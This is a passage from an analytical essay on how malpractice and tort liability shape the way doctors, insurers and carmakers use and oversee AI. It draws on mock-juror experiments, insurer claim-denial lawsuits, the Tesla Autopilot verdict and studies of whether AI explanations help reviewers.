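Suppose she would bear half the loss, so that X = −L/2. The threshold is then (−L/2) ÷ (−3L/2), or one third. If damages are $1 million and the AI has a 40 percent chance of being right, following it costs her an expected $300,000 (60 percent of $500,000), while overriding it costs $400,000 (40 percent of $1 million). To protect herself, she should follow the AI even though it is probably wrong. The threshold falls to zero if the developer would take all the blame, and rises to one half if she would bear the full loss either way.

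Wei and colleagues use the AI's overall accuracy for p. They conclude that a doctor protects herself best by always agreeing with an opaque AI, because regulators would be unlikely to approve a diagnostic tool that was wrong more than half the time. This ignores what the doctor knows about the patient. An AI that is right about 90 percent of patients might have only a 20 percent chance of being right when it gives a low score to a woman with jaw pain, and a doctor who realised this would be safer overriding it. If both kinds of mistake hurt patients equally, liability distorts her decision only when she puts the AI's chance of being right between a third and a half. A doctor who cannot judge individual outputs must rely on the AI's overall accuracy, but then following an accurate AI is often best for the patient too.

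### What an explanation changes

The other AI in the paper, the "AI Colleague", explains its conclusions as well as a human doctor would. Wei and colleagues assume that the doctor now has no excuse for following a wrong answer, because she could have checked the reasoning. She therefore bears the full loss for that mistake as well as for overriding a right answer. She can still approve every answer, or she can assess each one herself, which reduces her liability only if she is good enough at it.

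They give each doctor a diligence score, k, and each AI an explainability score, E, both between 0 and 1, and assume that

share of wrong answers she catches = k × p × E

share of right answers she wrongly overrules = (1 − k) × (1 − p × E)

If an AI is right 70 percent of the time and explains itself perfectly, independent assessment is safer for any doctor whose k is above 0.5. With weaker explanations (E = 0.5), k has to exceed about 0.81. Better explanations therefore make independent assessment the safer choice for more doctors.

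A doctor with a k of 0.8 and a perfectly explained AI would catch 56 percent of the AI's errors. The AI misdiagnoses 30 of every 100 patients, and she would miss about 13 of those errors. She would also wrongly overrule about four of its 70 correct diagnoses, so about 17 patients would get a wrong diagnosis instead of 30.

If every wrong diagnosis led to a $1 million award, this doctor's expected liability would be $174,000 per patient with the explained AI. With an equally accurate opaque AI that she always followed, it would be $150,000, because she would bear only half of each loss. She would therefore face less liability with the opaque AI, even though it harmed more patients. Explanations would reduce expected liability only for a doctor with a k above about 0.86.

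Developers have the opposite interest, because explanations shift responsibility to the doctor. Wei and colleagues think a developer could still be solely liable if an explanation misrepresented how the AI reached its answer and a diligent doctor could not have noticed. On these assumptions, liability would lead developers to offer explanations and many doctors to resist them.

Much depends on those assumptions. The formulas treat explanations as helpful by definition, but Digital Health Insights (2026) reports a study in *Nature Medicine* in which explanations sometimes did more harm than good when doctors and laypeople diagnosed skin lesions from images. The formulas also imply that a doctor catches a larger share of errors as the AI becomes more accurate, but someone who rarely sees errors may well stop looking for them. The assumptions about blame are easier to test because researchers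 can ask potential jurors.

### Following and rejecting advice on a cancer drug

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, ran the first experiment they knew of on how potential jurors judge doctors who receive treatment advice from AI. In March 2020 they recruited a representative sample of about 2,000 US adults, and they analysed 1,356 responses after exclusions, mostly for failed comprehension checks. Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used a system called Oncology-AI, which recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug (900 mg every three weeks) or an unusual one (4,500 mg). The doctor either accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

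In 2023, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults and 1,358 German adults (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). They also surveyed 248 German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on judge-appointed medical experts.

| Doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
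|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed AI, gave standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Followed AI, gave unusual dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Overrode AI, gave standard dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Overrode AI, gave unusual dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

The doctors had either followed bad AI advice or rejected good AI advice, and US participants judged the second group more harshly, as Wei and colleagues assume. In 2020, ratings were 1.22 points higher when the AI had recommended the dose the doctor gave, whichever dose that was, and 0.68 points higher when the doctor gave the standard dose.

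A doctor who rejects standard advice from an AI loses the advantages of both following standard care and following the AI, so she has a clear incentive to accept it. When the AI recommends something unusual, she can have only one of these advantages. In 2023 US participants rated accepting and rejecting such advice about equally. An emergency doctor who ignored an AI's low triage score and ordered a routine heart test would be in a similar position, since she would be following ordinary practice but not the AI.

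The AI's support raised US participants' ratings by only 0.42 points in 2023, about a third of the increase in 2020. Tobia and colleagues had predicted that the incentive to accept AI advice would grow as AI became more common. The drop may reflect changing attitudes to AI, or differences in how the two teams recruited and questioned people, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on the 2020 figures. German doctors were more lenient than either group of laypeople, and they rated following the AI equally highly whichever dose it recommended. These doctors came from four academic hospitals, so they may not resemble court-appointed experts.

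Both teams point out that they studied doctors whose hospital already had the AI. Their results don't show whether a hospital reduces its liability by buying an AI system.

### The radiologist who missed a brain bleed

Michael Bernstein, a psychologist at Brown University, and colleagues asked a question closer to a verdict, namely whether a radiologist had met the duty of care. Their experiment appeared in the journal *NEJM AI* in 2025, with 1,334 US adults according to 2 Minute Medicine. As Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes it, the radiologist in one scenario missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and in the other missed an abnormality in a patient's chest. Participants read one of five versions, which differed in whether the radiologist used an AI, whether the AI found the problem, and whether participants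 learned its error rate. For the brain bleed, Brown reports these results:

| Version | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and participants knew how often its all-clears were wrong | about 33% |
| AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. Disagreeing with the AI hurt the defence more than agreeing with it helped, and agreeing helped only a little. Bernstein suspects that people imagine AI "gets everything perfect". Participants who learned the AI's error rate were more sympathetic to radiologists who contradicted it. If half of an AI's alarms are false, a radiologist who dismisses one is not obviously careless.

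These results give hospitals and radiologists a reason to want good test data, but no particular reason to want an interpretable model, since a hospital can also measure the error rate of an opaque one.

*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, reports a later experiment by the same team. In it, 282 participants read about another missed brain bleed that an AI had correctly flagged. The patient received t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that is dangerous when the brain is bleeding, and suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist looked first without the AI and then again with it. Seventy-five percent of participants (106 of 142) sided with the patient when the radiologist looked once, compared with 53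 percent (74 of 140) when the radiologist looked twice.

Reading a scan twice takes longer, and Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* notes that hospitals often adopt AI to save time. But a radiologist who records an opinion before seeing the AI's answer has evidence of independent judgement. Participants gave the radiologist credit for that judgement even though it had not helped the patient.

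### Putting the verdicts into the calculation

These percentages can replace the guess that a doctor who follows a wrong AI bears half the loss. Suppose a radiologist loses 50 percent of cases after agreeing with a wrong AI, and 75 percent after overriding a correct one. Following is then safer when the AI has more than a 40 percent chance of being right:

0.50 ÷ (0.50 + 0.75) = 0.40

So there is pressure to follow the AI, but less than in the example with a threshold of one third. If reading twice cuts the second figure to 53 percent, the threshold rises to about 49 percent and the pressure nearly disappears. This assumes that reading twice makes no difference when the radiologist and the AI both miss the bleed, which is still unknown (AJMC, 2026).

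A larger problem is that the calculation treats every mistake as equally likely to lead to a lawsuit. A radiologist who accepts a false alarm will often cause nothing worse than another scan, and few patients would sue over that. (A stroke patient might, if the false alarm kept her from getting t-PA she needed.) So when the AI raises an alarm, the radiologist may be safer accepting it even at odds well below 40 percent. When the AI gives the all-clear, the radiologist usually risks little by ordering a further test anyway. Fear of a jury might then lead radiologists to order more tests, as it seems to have done with doctors treating military patients, rather than to follow the AI.

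### Would jurors care whether the AI explained itself?

No published experiment seems to have asked mock jurors to compare doctors whose AI explained its advice with doctors whose AI did not. The idea that an explanation shifts blame to the doctor is therefore still an assumption.

The closest test is *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023), which measured people's judgments of blame rather than legal liability. In one scenario, which closely resembles the triage case, a woman goes to an emergency room after three days of nausea and discomfort in her left arm, and the hospital's AI classes her as non-critical. She waits eight hours and then, depending on the version, either sees a doctor or dies of a heart attack. The AI's explanation also varies between versions. It gives no reason for its classification, cites her lack of pre-existing conditions, or cites the fact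 that she is a woman.

The 406 participants blamed the developer and the hospital about as much when the AI gave the medical reason as when it gave none. When the reason was her sex, they blamed the developer more, and they blamed the hospital more than when the reason was medical. An earlier experiment, in which 209 people considered the case of a rejected job applicant, gave similar results. If jurors react the same way, an explanation adds little to a firm's liability unless it reveals an indefensible reason. A firm might therefore prefer not to display its AI's reasons if it suspected they were indefensible. But no doctor in the scenario had to decide whether to believe the AI, so the experiment does not show whether explanations would change how jurors judge that decision.

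Some indirect evidence comes from a much older kind of decision aid. In *The Influence of a Physician's Use of a Diagnostic Decision Aid*, Arkes, Shaffer and Medow (2008) sent a filmed malpractice trial about suspected appendicitis to a national sample of people eligible for jury service. In some versions the doctor used the Alvarado score, a simple scorecard based on symptoms, signs and blood results. Using it did not affect whether participants thought the doctor had met the standard of care. But among doctors judged to have fallen short of that standard, participants wanted harsher punishment for those who had defied the score.

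Their earlier conference abstract, *Does Decision Aid Use Influence Malpractice Verdicts?* (2006), reported from 655 usable responses that participants were also more likely to find against a doctor who ignored a high score. The published article's weaker conclusion is safer to rely on. Even so, people can resent a doctor for overriding an aid that anyone can read, so making an AI interpretable might not remove the penalty for overriding it.

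### From a questionnaire to a courtroom

In the experiments on AI advice, participants read a short scenario and answered alone, without hearing opposing experts. At trial, a defense expert could explain why the doctor had good reason to distrust the AI in that case. The scenarios also assumed that the doctor's decision harmed the patient, which a real claimant often struggles to prove.

Real jurors also deliberate, which could make the differences larger. Juries usually end up agreeing with whichever side has a majority at the start. If 75 percent of potential jurors side with the patient, about 94 percent of randomly chosen twelve-person juries will begin with a majority for her. That share falls to about 47 percent if only 53 percent of potential jurors side with her. A gap of 22 percentage points between individuals could thus become a gap of more than 40 points between juries, though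 good lawyers and experts might shrink it.

The results may not carry over to other professions either. Olvera, Kipp and colleagues (2020) found that jurors thought auditors more negligent when an AI, rather than the audit team, chose which irregularities to follow up. But *Can artificial intelligence reduce the effect of independence conflicts on audit firm liability?* found that using AI helped audit firms that seemed too close to their clients, perhaps because an AI looks less partial than a person. Jurors may therefore judge a professional who hands a task to an AI differently from one who rejects an AI's advice.

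Jurors' opinions affect practice only if professionals anticipate them, and the most direct evidence that they do also comes from auditing. In *The effects of control risk and litigation risk on decision aid reliance*, Gomaa, Hunton and Rose (2008) gave 118 audit practitioners a case to work on with a decision aid. The auditors relied more on its recommendation when the risk of a lawsuit was high. According to *Auditors & Decision Aids*, a seminar abstract on the experiment, the recommendation was deliberately unrealistic, yet the auditors tended to follow it when the risk of a lawsuit was high and the client's internal controls were weak. Those who relied on it most had little confidence in their final decisions, but believed that using the aid would help them defend those decisions in court.

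## Does liability produce real human review?

The auditors were free to reject an unrealistic recommendation but followed it, so their review was nominal. A court or a researcher has to look at how reviewers work to learn whether liability leads firms to pay for real review.

### How to tell real review from nominal review

The quickest way to check whether a human review was real is to measure how long it took. A reviewer who spends less time on a case than it takes to read the file has not reviewed it. A long review time is weaker evidence, because the reviewer may have spent it filling in forms.

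The reviewer also needs to see information the model did not use. If the screen shows only the triage score and the data behind it, she cannot notice that the model left out the patient's jaw pain. She must also be able to change the result herself. If overruling the system takes a manager's signature and a written justification, while agreeing takes one click, a busy reviewer will mostly agree.

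The rate of overruling is harder to interpret. Suppose a model is wrong in 5 percent of cases. A reviewer who overrules it in 1 percent of cases has caught at most a fifth of its errors. A reviewer who overrules it in 5 percent may have caught anywhere from none to all of them, depending on which cases she overruled.

The last thing to check is how the employer treats the reviewer afterwards. If it disciplines her for disagreeing with the system but not for missing its mistakes, she has little reason to look for them.

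Planted errors remain the best test. Airport security software already inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices. A hospital could do the same with triage scores, provided that it withdrew each false score before anyone acted on it. The hospital would need to plant many errors. If staff caught 20 of 50, their true catch rate would probably lie between 26 and 54 percent. In the earlier example, the interpretable model was safer only if doctors caught more than 28 percent of its errors, so 50 planted errors would not quite be enough to show that it was safer. If staff caught 80 of 200, the range would narrow to between 33 and 47 percent, entirely above that threshold.

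### A second per claim

Health insurers employ doctors and nurses to decide whether treatment is medically necessary, and reporters have obtained internal records from two of the largest.

Cigna's PxDx system compares the diagnosis on a claim with a list of diagnoses for which the company will pay for a given test or procedure. If they do not match, a Cigna doctor signs the denial. ProPublica reported in March 2023, from company records, that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of work. At five minutes per claim it would have been 25,000 hours. The lawsuit that followed makes a similar allegation, of batches that doctors denied at about one claim a second, according to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*.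 (Potter is a former Cigna executive who now campaigns against the industry.)

Cigna replies that PxDx is simple sorting software, not AI, and that it does not deny anyone care because it checks claims only after treatment. The patient may still get the bill, however. If Cigna's description is right, PxDx is about as interpretable as software can be, and any Cigna doctor could have understood why it flagged a claim. But the doctors allegedly never opened the file, and a more interpretable system would not have changed that.

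UnitedHealth's nH Predict compares a patient leaving hospital with a database of about six million others and predicts how many days of care the patient will need. The lead plaintiff in a lawsuit over the tool is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

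Potter reports that internal documents showed a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1 percent of the model's prediction, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If the target applied to each stay, a 20-day prediction left less than five hours of leeway. If it applied to each employee's average, someone who gave one patient extra days would have had to take them from another. Either way, the reviewer's incentives all favored agreeing with the model. This is the strongest sign of nominal review in the two cases, and it does not depend on whether staff could follow the model's reasoning.

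The best-known figure is weaker evidence. The complaint alleges that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed these denials, and that about 90 percent of the appealed denials were reversed. For every 100,000 denials, that would be about 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Those 180 patients probably had unusually strong cases, so the reversal rate doesn't establish that the model was wrong about 90 percent of the 99,800 denials that patients didn't appeal.

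Private Medicare insurers as a whole denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients or doctors appealed about 12 percent of the denials and won more than 80 percent of those appeals. So the insurers reversed roughly 300,000 denials, or nearly one in ten. Some of those reversals will reflect late paperwork rather than a careless first review.

### What the courts have decided

No court has yet found that either company's review was a sham. The rulings so far decide only which claims can continue.

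In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because Medicare law overrides them. The dismissed claims included bad faith, the one closest to tort. The contract claim over UnitedHealth's promise that physicians would decide survived. The company has since had to turn over internal information, and as of late September 2026 it was still defending the case, as Potter describes. Humana, which used the same tool, faces a class action on nearly identical facts.

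In March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of the Cigna case proceed on the theory that the denials violated the terms of health plans under which a medical director decides. Most employer health plans fall under ERISA, a federal statute that generally allows patients to recover only the benefit they should have received, sometimes with legal fees.

That limit weakens deterrence. In an invented example, an insurer denies claims for a $350 test, and one denial in ten is wrong. Real review costs $15 per claim and catches every mistake, so the insurer also pays out an average of $35 per claim that it would otherwise have kept, for a total of $50. With nominal review, if 5 percent of the wrongly refused patients appeal, the insurer pays an average of $1.75 per claim. Even if a class action made it repay all of them, it would pay $35 per claim, still $15 less than with real review. An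 insurer that only ever has to pay what it already owed therefore loses no money by skipping real review, apart from legal costs and any harm to its reputation.

Both surviving claims also depend on what the insurer promised, so an insurer could respond by rewording its documents. That would help a Medicare insurer less, because federal rules separately require a physician or other qualified professional to review a denial made on medical grounds.

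California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, signed in September 2024 and in effect since January 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed professional must make that decision after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. The software may not rely solely on data about groups of patients, and state regulators can inspect it.

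An insurer would struggle to show that a reviewer who signed off in one second had met the duty to consider the patient's history. But the Act sets no minimum review time, requires no test of which errors reviewers catch, and does not protect reviewers from discipline for overruling the software. It relies on regulators for enforcement and gives patients no new right to sue. It also does not cover private Medicare plans or employers that insure their own workers, because federal law governs both. It therefore would not have helped Lokken's family, even if they had lived in California.

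### The driver who dropped his phone

A driver supervising automation has a harder job than the insurer's doctor, who could take five minutes to review a claim. The driver has to notice a failure within seconds, after hours in which nothing went wrong.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. Autopilot steers and controls speed but needs an attentive driver. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

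In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a Miami jury in August 2025 assigned 67 percent of the fault to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla, and valued the losses at about $129 million. Tesla's share was $42.6 million, with $19.5 million for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

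The plaintiffs said the car should have had three more features: a limit on where Autopilot would work, a camera to check that the driver was watching the road, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The first two are about supervision, as the limit would have kept Autopilot off roads where it needed the most watching.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), filed in support of Tesla, argues that these features were not customary in 2019 and that no car then on sale would have prevented the crash. The argument about custom is not very strong. Since 2017, General Motors had been selling a system that had a driver-facing camera and worked only on mapped highways, and a whole industry can be too slow to adopt safety equipment, as the tugs without radios showed. The argument about causation is stronger because McGee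 had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's own speed control, and a camera alert might not have made him lift it.

Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025) reports that Tesla had refused to settle for $60 million. In October 2025 the judge sanctioned the company for "willful" violations after a researcher recovered crash data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist. She upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that in July Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation. The cut would reduce the total from $243 million to about $170 million. Without any punitive damages, Tesla would owe $42.6 million, less than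 the settlement it refused.

Tesla's clearest change since the verdict was to stop using the term "Autopilot" in its California marketing. It did so because the state's motor vehicle department had found the term misleading and threatened to suspend its dealer licence for 30 days. The department had been investigating since 2021, according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading ‘Autopilot’ marketing* (2026). Tesla improved its supervision of drivers before the verdict. It began using a cabin camera to monitor them in 2021, and in December 2023, after a federal investigation, it recalled about two million cars to strengthen the alerts. Families had already sued over other Autopilot crashes, so the threat of liability may have contributed to these improvements.

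### Who takes the blame for an impossible job?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that blame for an automated system's failure tends to land on the nearest human, even one who had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, she argued, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the system and the company behind it. One example is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot switched itself off. Because the automation usually flew the plane at that height, the pilots had little practice doing so by hand, and they made serious errors that stalled the aircraft.

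Htin argues in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, a 2026 commentary in Harvard's law and technology journal, that a law requiring someone to oversee a system that rarely fails may demand what nobody can reliably do. If it does, the overseer breaks the law just by taking the job. People stop paying attention to such systems, and they trust machines too readily. In one experiment, every participant in a simulated fire followed a robot that had already malfunctioned instead of taking a marked exit. Htin also puts Selbst's objection in Hand's terms, arguing that if a tool finds patterns invisible to people, the burden of checking it (B) approaches infinity.

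Htin's main example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while its safety driver was streaming a television show. Prosecutors charged the driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but did not charge the company. Uber settled with the victim's family, so it bore the civil cost while the driver took the criminal blame. The case therefore gives Elish's argument mixed support, and it is a fairly good example of tort law reaching the company.

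*Benavides* is also mixed evidence. The jury assigned 67 percent of the fault to the driver, McGee, who had settled separately with the plaintiffs. That reduced the compensation Tesla owed by about $86 million, and to that extent McGee did serve as a crumple zone. But the jury also blamed Tesla for how it had set up his role as driver, and the punitive damages exceeded the reduction.

The best reply to the objection, which Htin largely adopts, is that courts can hold the firm that designed the review liable when the design made failure likely. A hospital cannot make its doctors permanently vigilant, but it can give them fewer patients or train them on how the model fails. Institutions can also add what Htin calls friction, such as requiring a judge to write down her reasoning before seeing a defendant's risk score. These precautions have ordinary prices, so B, the burden of precaution, is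 no longer infinite, and a court can compare it with the harm.

As with the nurse's checkpoint, the claimant would still need evidence that better review would have caught the error in her case. Only the hospital can collect that evidence, and it may prefer not to.

Htin goes too far in arguing that a deployer automatically breaches its duty by using an opaque model in a high-stakes setting without aids such as heat maps. That rule makes sense only if such aids help reviewers catch mistakes.

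### Do explanations help reviewers catch mistakes?

The largest recent test, a *Nature Medicine* study of skin diagnosis, suggests that the answer depends on the reviewer. Researchers from MIT, Columbia, Stanford and elsewhere published its two experiments in August 2026. The preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025), reports 623 lay participants and 153 primary care physicians. The laypeople judged whether moles were cancerous, and the physicians listed possible diagnoses. Some participants saw only the AI's answer. Others also saw similar images, a heat map of the regions that influenced the model, or a written explanation from a language model.

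When the AI was right, written explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by 13.4 percent, more than the bare answer did. When it was wrong, Digital Health Insights reports, their accuracy fell by 21.1 percent with an explanation and by 14.6 percent without one. The explanations made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong, and made them more confident in wrong answers. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that participants often found vague, generic reasons more convincing.

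Explanations harmed the laypeople most when the AI was wrong, which is when a reviewer is needed. Drivers and many loan officers are probably more like these laypeople than like physicians.

The physicians resisted wrong advice better. Their accuracy improved by 25.8 percent with the AI's answer alone and by 17.7 percent with a written explanation, a difference that was not statistically significant. The explanations did not help them diagnose, though they did not clearly hurt either. With explanations, the physicians' confidence tracked more closely whether they were right, which is useful because a doctor who knows when she is unsure can order another test.

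Specialists may gain more from explanations. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) compared dermatologists using an AI that gave reasons in their own clinical terms with dermatologists using an ordinary AI. The explanations improved accuracy by 2.8 percentage points. An earlier paper on such a system, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that explanations increased dermatologists' trust in the AI and confidence in their diagnoses. More trust may not make them better reviewers, since the laypeople in the skin study trusted the AI too much.

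All of these explanations were added to image models, so the results are little evidence about interpretable models that use tabular data. They do weaken the argument that a hospital shows reasonable care by adding a display. When users see the explanation may matter more. Participants in the *Nature Medicine* study relied on the AI more when they saw its explanation before forming their own view, which supports making users commit to an opinion first. The radiologists who read the scan twice did commit to a first opinion, and mock jurors gave them credit for it.

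### What doctors expect the law to do

Fear of liability could still make doctors review an AI's advice more carefully, regardless of what the display shows. For *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, Mansi and Riedl (2025) interviewed ten US physicians about a hypothetical AI that recommended drug doses. All ten worried about relying on it too much, and eight expected doctors to start accepting its recommendations automatically. One described a case in which an AI attributes a patient's chest pain to reflux, and the doctor treats the reflux and misses a heart attack.

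Nine of the ten doctors said they would look at the patient's details first and turn to the AI last, as a check, which is close to what the skin study recommends. But they had plenty of time when describing their habits to a researcher, and they expected to be short of time on the ward. One found it "very tempting" not to have to think on a busy day.

Most of the doctors interviewed also said they would disregard the AI if it disagreed with them, because following it might expose them to more liability. If they did, the AI could never correct their mistakes. Experiments with mock jurors suggest that the doctors have the liability risk backwards, since jurors were harder on doctors who overrode a correct AI. Mansi and Riedl cite earlier research in which doctors misjudged their legal risk and changed their practice anyway. Ten interviews are too few to establish how common this belief is,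 but they show that the law's effect on review depends partly on doctors' mistaken beliefs about the law.

The doctors judged the AI's explanation together with the rest of the screen, including the patient's record and the clinical references. One doctor said they would stop trusting everything else if the AI's reasoning left out a known risk of a drug. A flawed explanation can thus prompt a real check, provided the doctor knows the subject well enough to notice the flaw.

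Better explanations for doctors do not help a patient when an insurer's employee reviews the claim. *Implications of Current Litigation on the Design of AI Systems* (Mansi and Riedl, 2025) examines 12 US lawsuits and 19 other reports of harm from AI in healthcare. Eleven of the lawsuits involved systems that took over part of doctors' clinical decision-making, and the paper singles out insurers that use AI to deny claims. It recommends also designing explanations for patients and their lawyers, who have more reason than the insurer's staff to find mistakes.

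Several of the interviewed doctors were already thinking about the record they would leave. One felt more comfortable prescribing a drug after documenting that a specialist's notes supported it. Another worried about having to log each time they accepted or rejected the AI's advice, because a lawyer might later ask which guidelines justified the decision.

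## When does liability produce only paperwork and risk transfer?

A firm that builds or uses AI can cut its expected liability in several ways that cost less than making the system safer. It can document that staff followed a procedure, choose a post-hoc explanation that favors it, tell users to check the output themselves, or use contracts and insurance to make someone else pay. Any of these can lower the firm's legal costs without reducing the number of people hurt.

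### Showing that staff followed the procedure

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how US employers responded to the civil rights laws of the 1960s, which banned discrimination but were vague about how to comply. Employers set up equal-opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. Some of these changed how employers treated people. Others were what Edelman called symbolic structures, which look like compliance whether or not they have any effect. Lawyers and personnel managers recommended them as protection against lawsuits. They became so common that judges began to see them as what a law-abiding employer does, which meant that firms had helped define what obeying the law meant.

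In 2011, Edelman and colleagues tested this on about 1,000 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. Over that period, judges became more likely to accept the existence of such structures as evidence of fair treatment without asking whether they worked.

AI law is similarly vague. Nobody yet knows exactly what "reasonable care" requires of a hospital that uses a triage model, and hospitals are working it out by watching each other. If most of them adopt a form on which doctors certify their independent judgement, a court applying the Bolam test might accept using the form as responsible practice.

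*False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Chung, Chung et al., 2024) predicted that firms would spend heavily on explainable models to limit their legal risk, even if those models were no safer or more accurate. It warned that AI governance could become a "box-ticking" exercise. The prediction relied partly on the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, which the Commission later withdrew, so firms never faced some of the legal pressure the paper anticipated.

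The best experimental evidence on box-ticking comes from *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues, 2025). The 194 participants were graduate students on a course in software engineering and machine learning, most with some experience in the field. Each spent about eight hours designing explanations for a device that checks eye photographs for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. They had to explain both the device in general and an individual patient's result.

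In the first experiment, 124 participants received one of six versions of a policy on explanations. The policy was either a single sentence or that sentence plus a detailed list of requirements. Its stated purpose was either to help people work with the AI or to preserve people's dignity, and some versions stated no purpose. Participants assessed their own compliance. The wording made almost no difference, and many participants reported meeting requirements they had plainly missed. In the second experiment, all 70 participants received the detailed requirements, and their grades depended on following them.

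Grading raised compliance with almost every requirement, though some rates stayed low. Only 47 percent of participants told people how to report misuse or harm, and only 20 percent stated what personal data the device used. The explanations hardly improved. The researchers judged that 88 percent of the patient explanations in the first experiment, and 86 percent in the second, would probably confuse anyone without machine learning expertise. One participant printed the raw SHAP values for the image's top row of pixels. Only four patient explanations were written at the eighth-grade reading level the policy asked for. Grading did lead more participants to address how people would use the device, for example by telling patients what to do next.

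Nahar and colleagues tested the effects of policy rules and grades, not lawsuits. A grader checks for the required items, whereas a claimant's lawyer would ask the nurse whether she understood the explanation. The students also had no access to nurses, patients or professional designers, all of whom a company could hire. Still, most of the students seem to have produced useless explanations in good faith. A court may therefore struggle to tell from a firm's extensive documentation whether the firm was protecting itself or had tried and failed to help users.

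### Choosing the explanation that suits the firm

A firm acting in bad faith has more options. Sebastian Bordt and colleagues argued in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) that post-hoc explanations work badly when the giver and the receiver have opposing interests. A bank defending a refusal wants it to stand, whereas a developer debugging its own model wants to find the fault.

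Post-hoc explanations vary with the method, its settings and the comparison group, so a bank can try several combinations and disclose the most convenient result. An applicant will struggle to prove that result false, because it is a genuine output of an accepted method.

In the earlier SHAP example, the applicant's short credit history counted against her in one comparison and not in the other. If she suspected the bank was using short histories to penalise young people, the bank could choose the comparison in which her credit history did not count against her.

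Trying more methods makes a convenient answer easier to find. Suppose a bank has five acceptable methods, each with a 50 percent chance of naming the awkward factor. If their results were independent, the chance that at least one would leave it out would be 97 percent (1 − 0.5⁵). Real methods' results are correlated, so the true figure would be lower, but Blattner and colleagues found that even the better tools often disagreed.

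Bordt and colleagues showed that firms could exploit this freedom, but they did not document a firm doing so. A regulator could remove much of this freedom by making lenders fix their method and comparison group in advance. A court could also let the applicant's expert test the model directly, so that the applicant would not have to rely on the lender's explanation.

### Records that a firm would rather not have

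Records can also help the claimant. Suppose an engineer at the triage developer reports in March that the model underrates women with jaw pain, and the hospital sends the heart patient home in June. Her lawyers can use the report to prove that the developer foresaw the danger, instead of having to argue that it should have. The report could also support a claim for punitive damages.

A firm that fears this may decide not to run the test, or to discuss the results only by phone, because an adverse inference is a weak threat when no record ever existed. A firm that intends to fix what it finds should fear this least, because a report followed by a prompt repair is good evidence of care.

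Nobody seems to have measured whether this fear reduces the testing of AI, but there is better evidence from cybersecurity. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed dozens of lawyers, insurers and technical investigators who respond to data breaches. The lawyers often told investigators not to write a full report, or to leave out their recommendations, because people suing over the breach might obtain the report. This could leave the company's own security staff without a written account of what had gone wrong. The interviews cannot establish how many later breaches this caused.

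Allegations about Meta are closer to AI products. In September 2025, whistleblowers told the US Senate that the company's lawyers had blocked or edited research into harm to children in virtual reality. Meta denied this. The alleged restrictions followed a damaging leak of internal research in 2021, so fear of bad publicity, fear of lawsuits or both could explain them.

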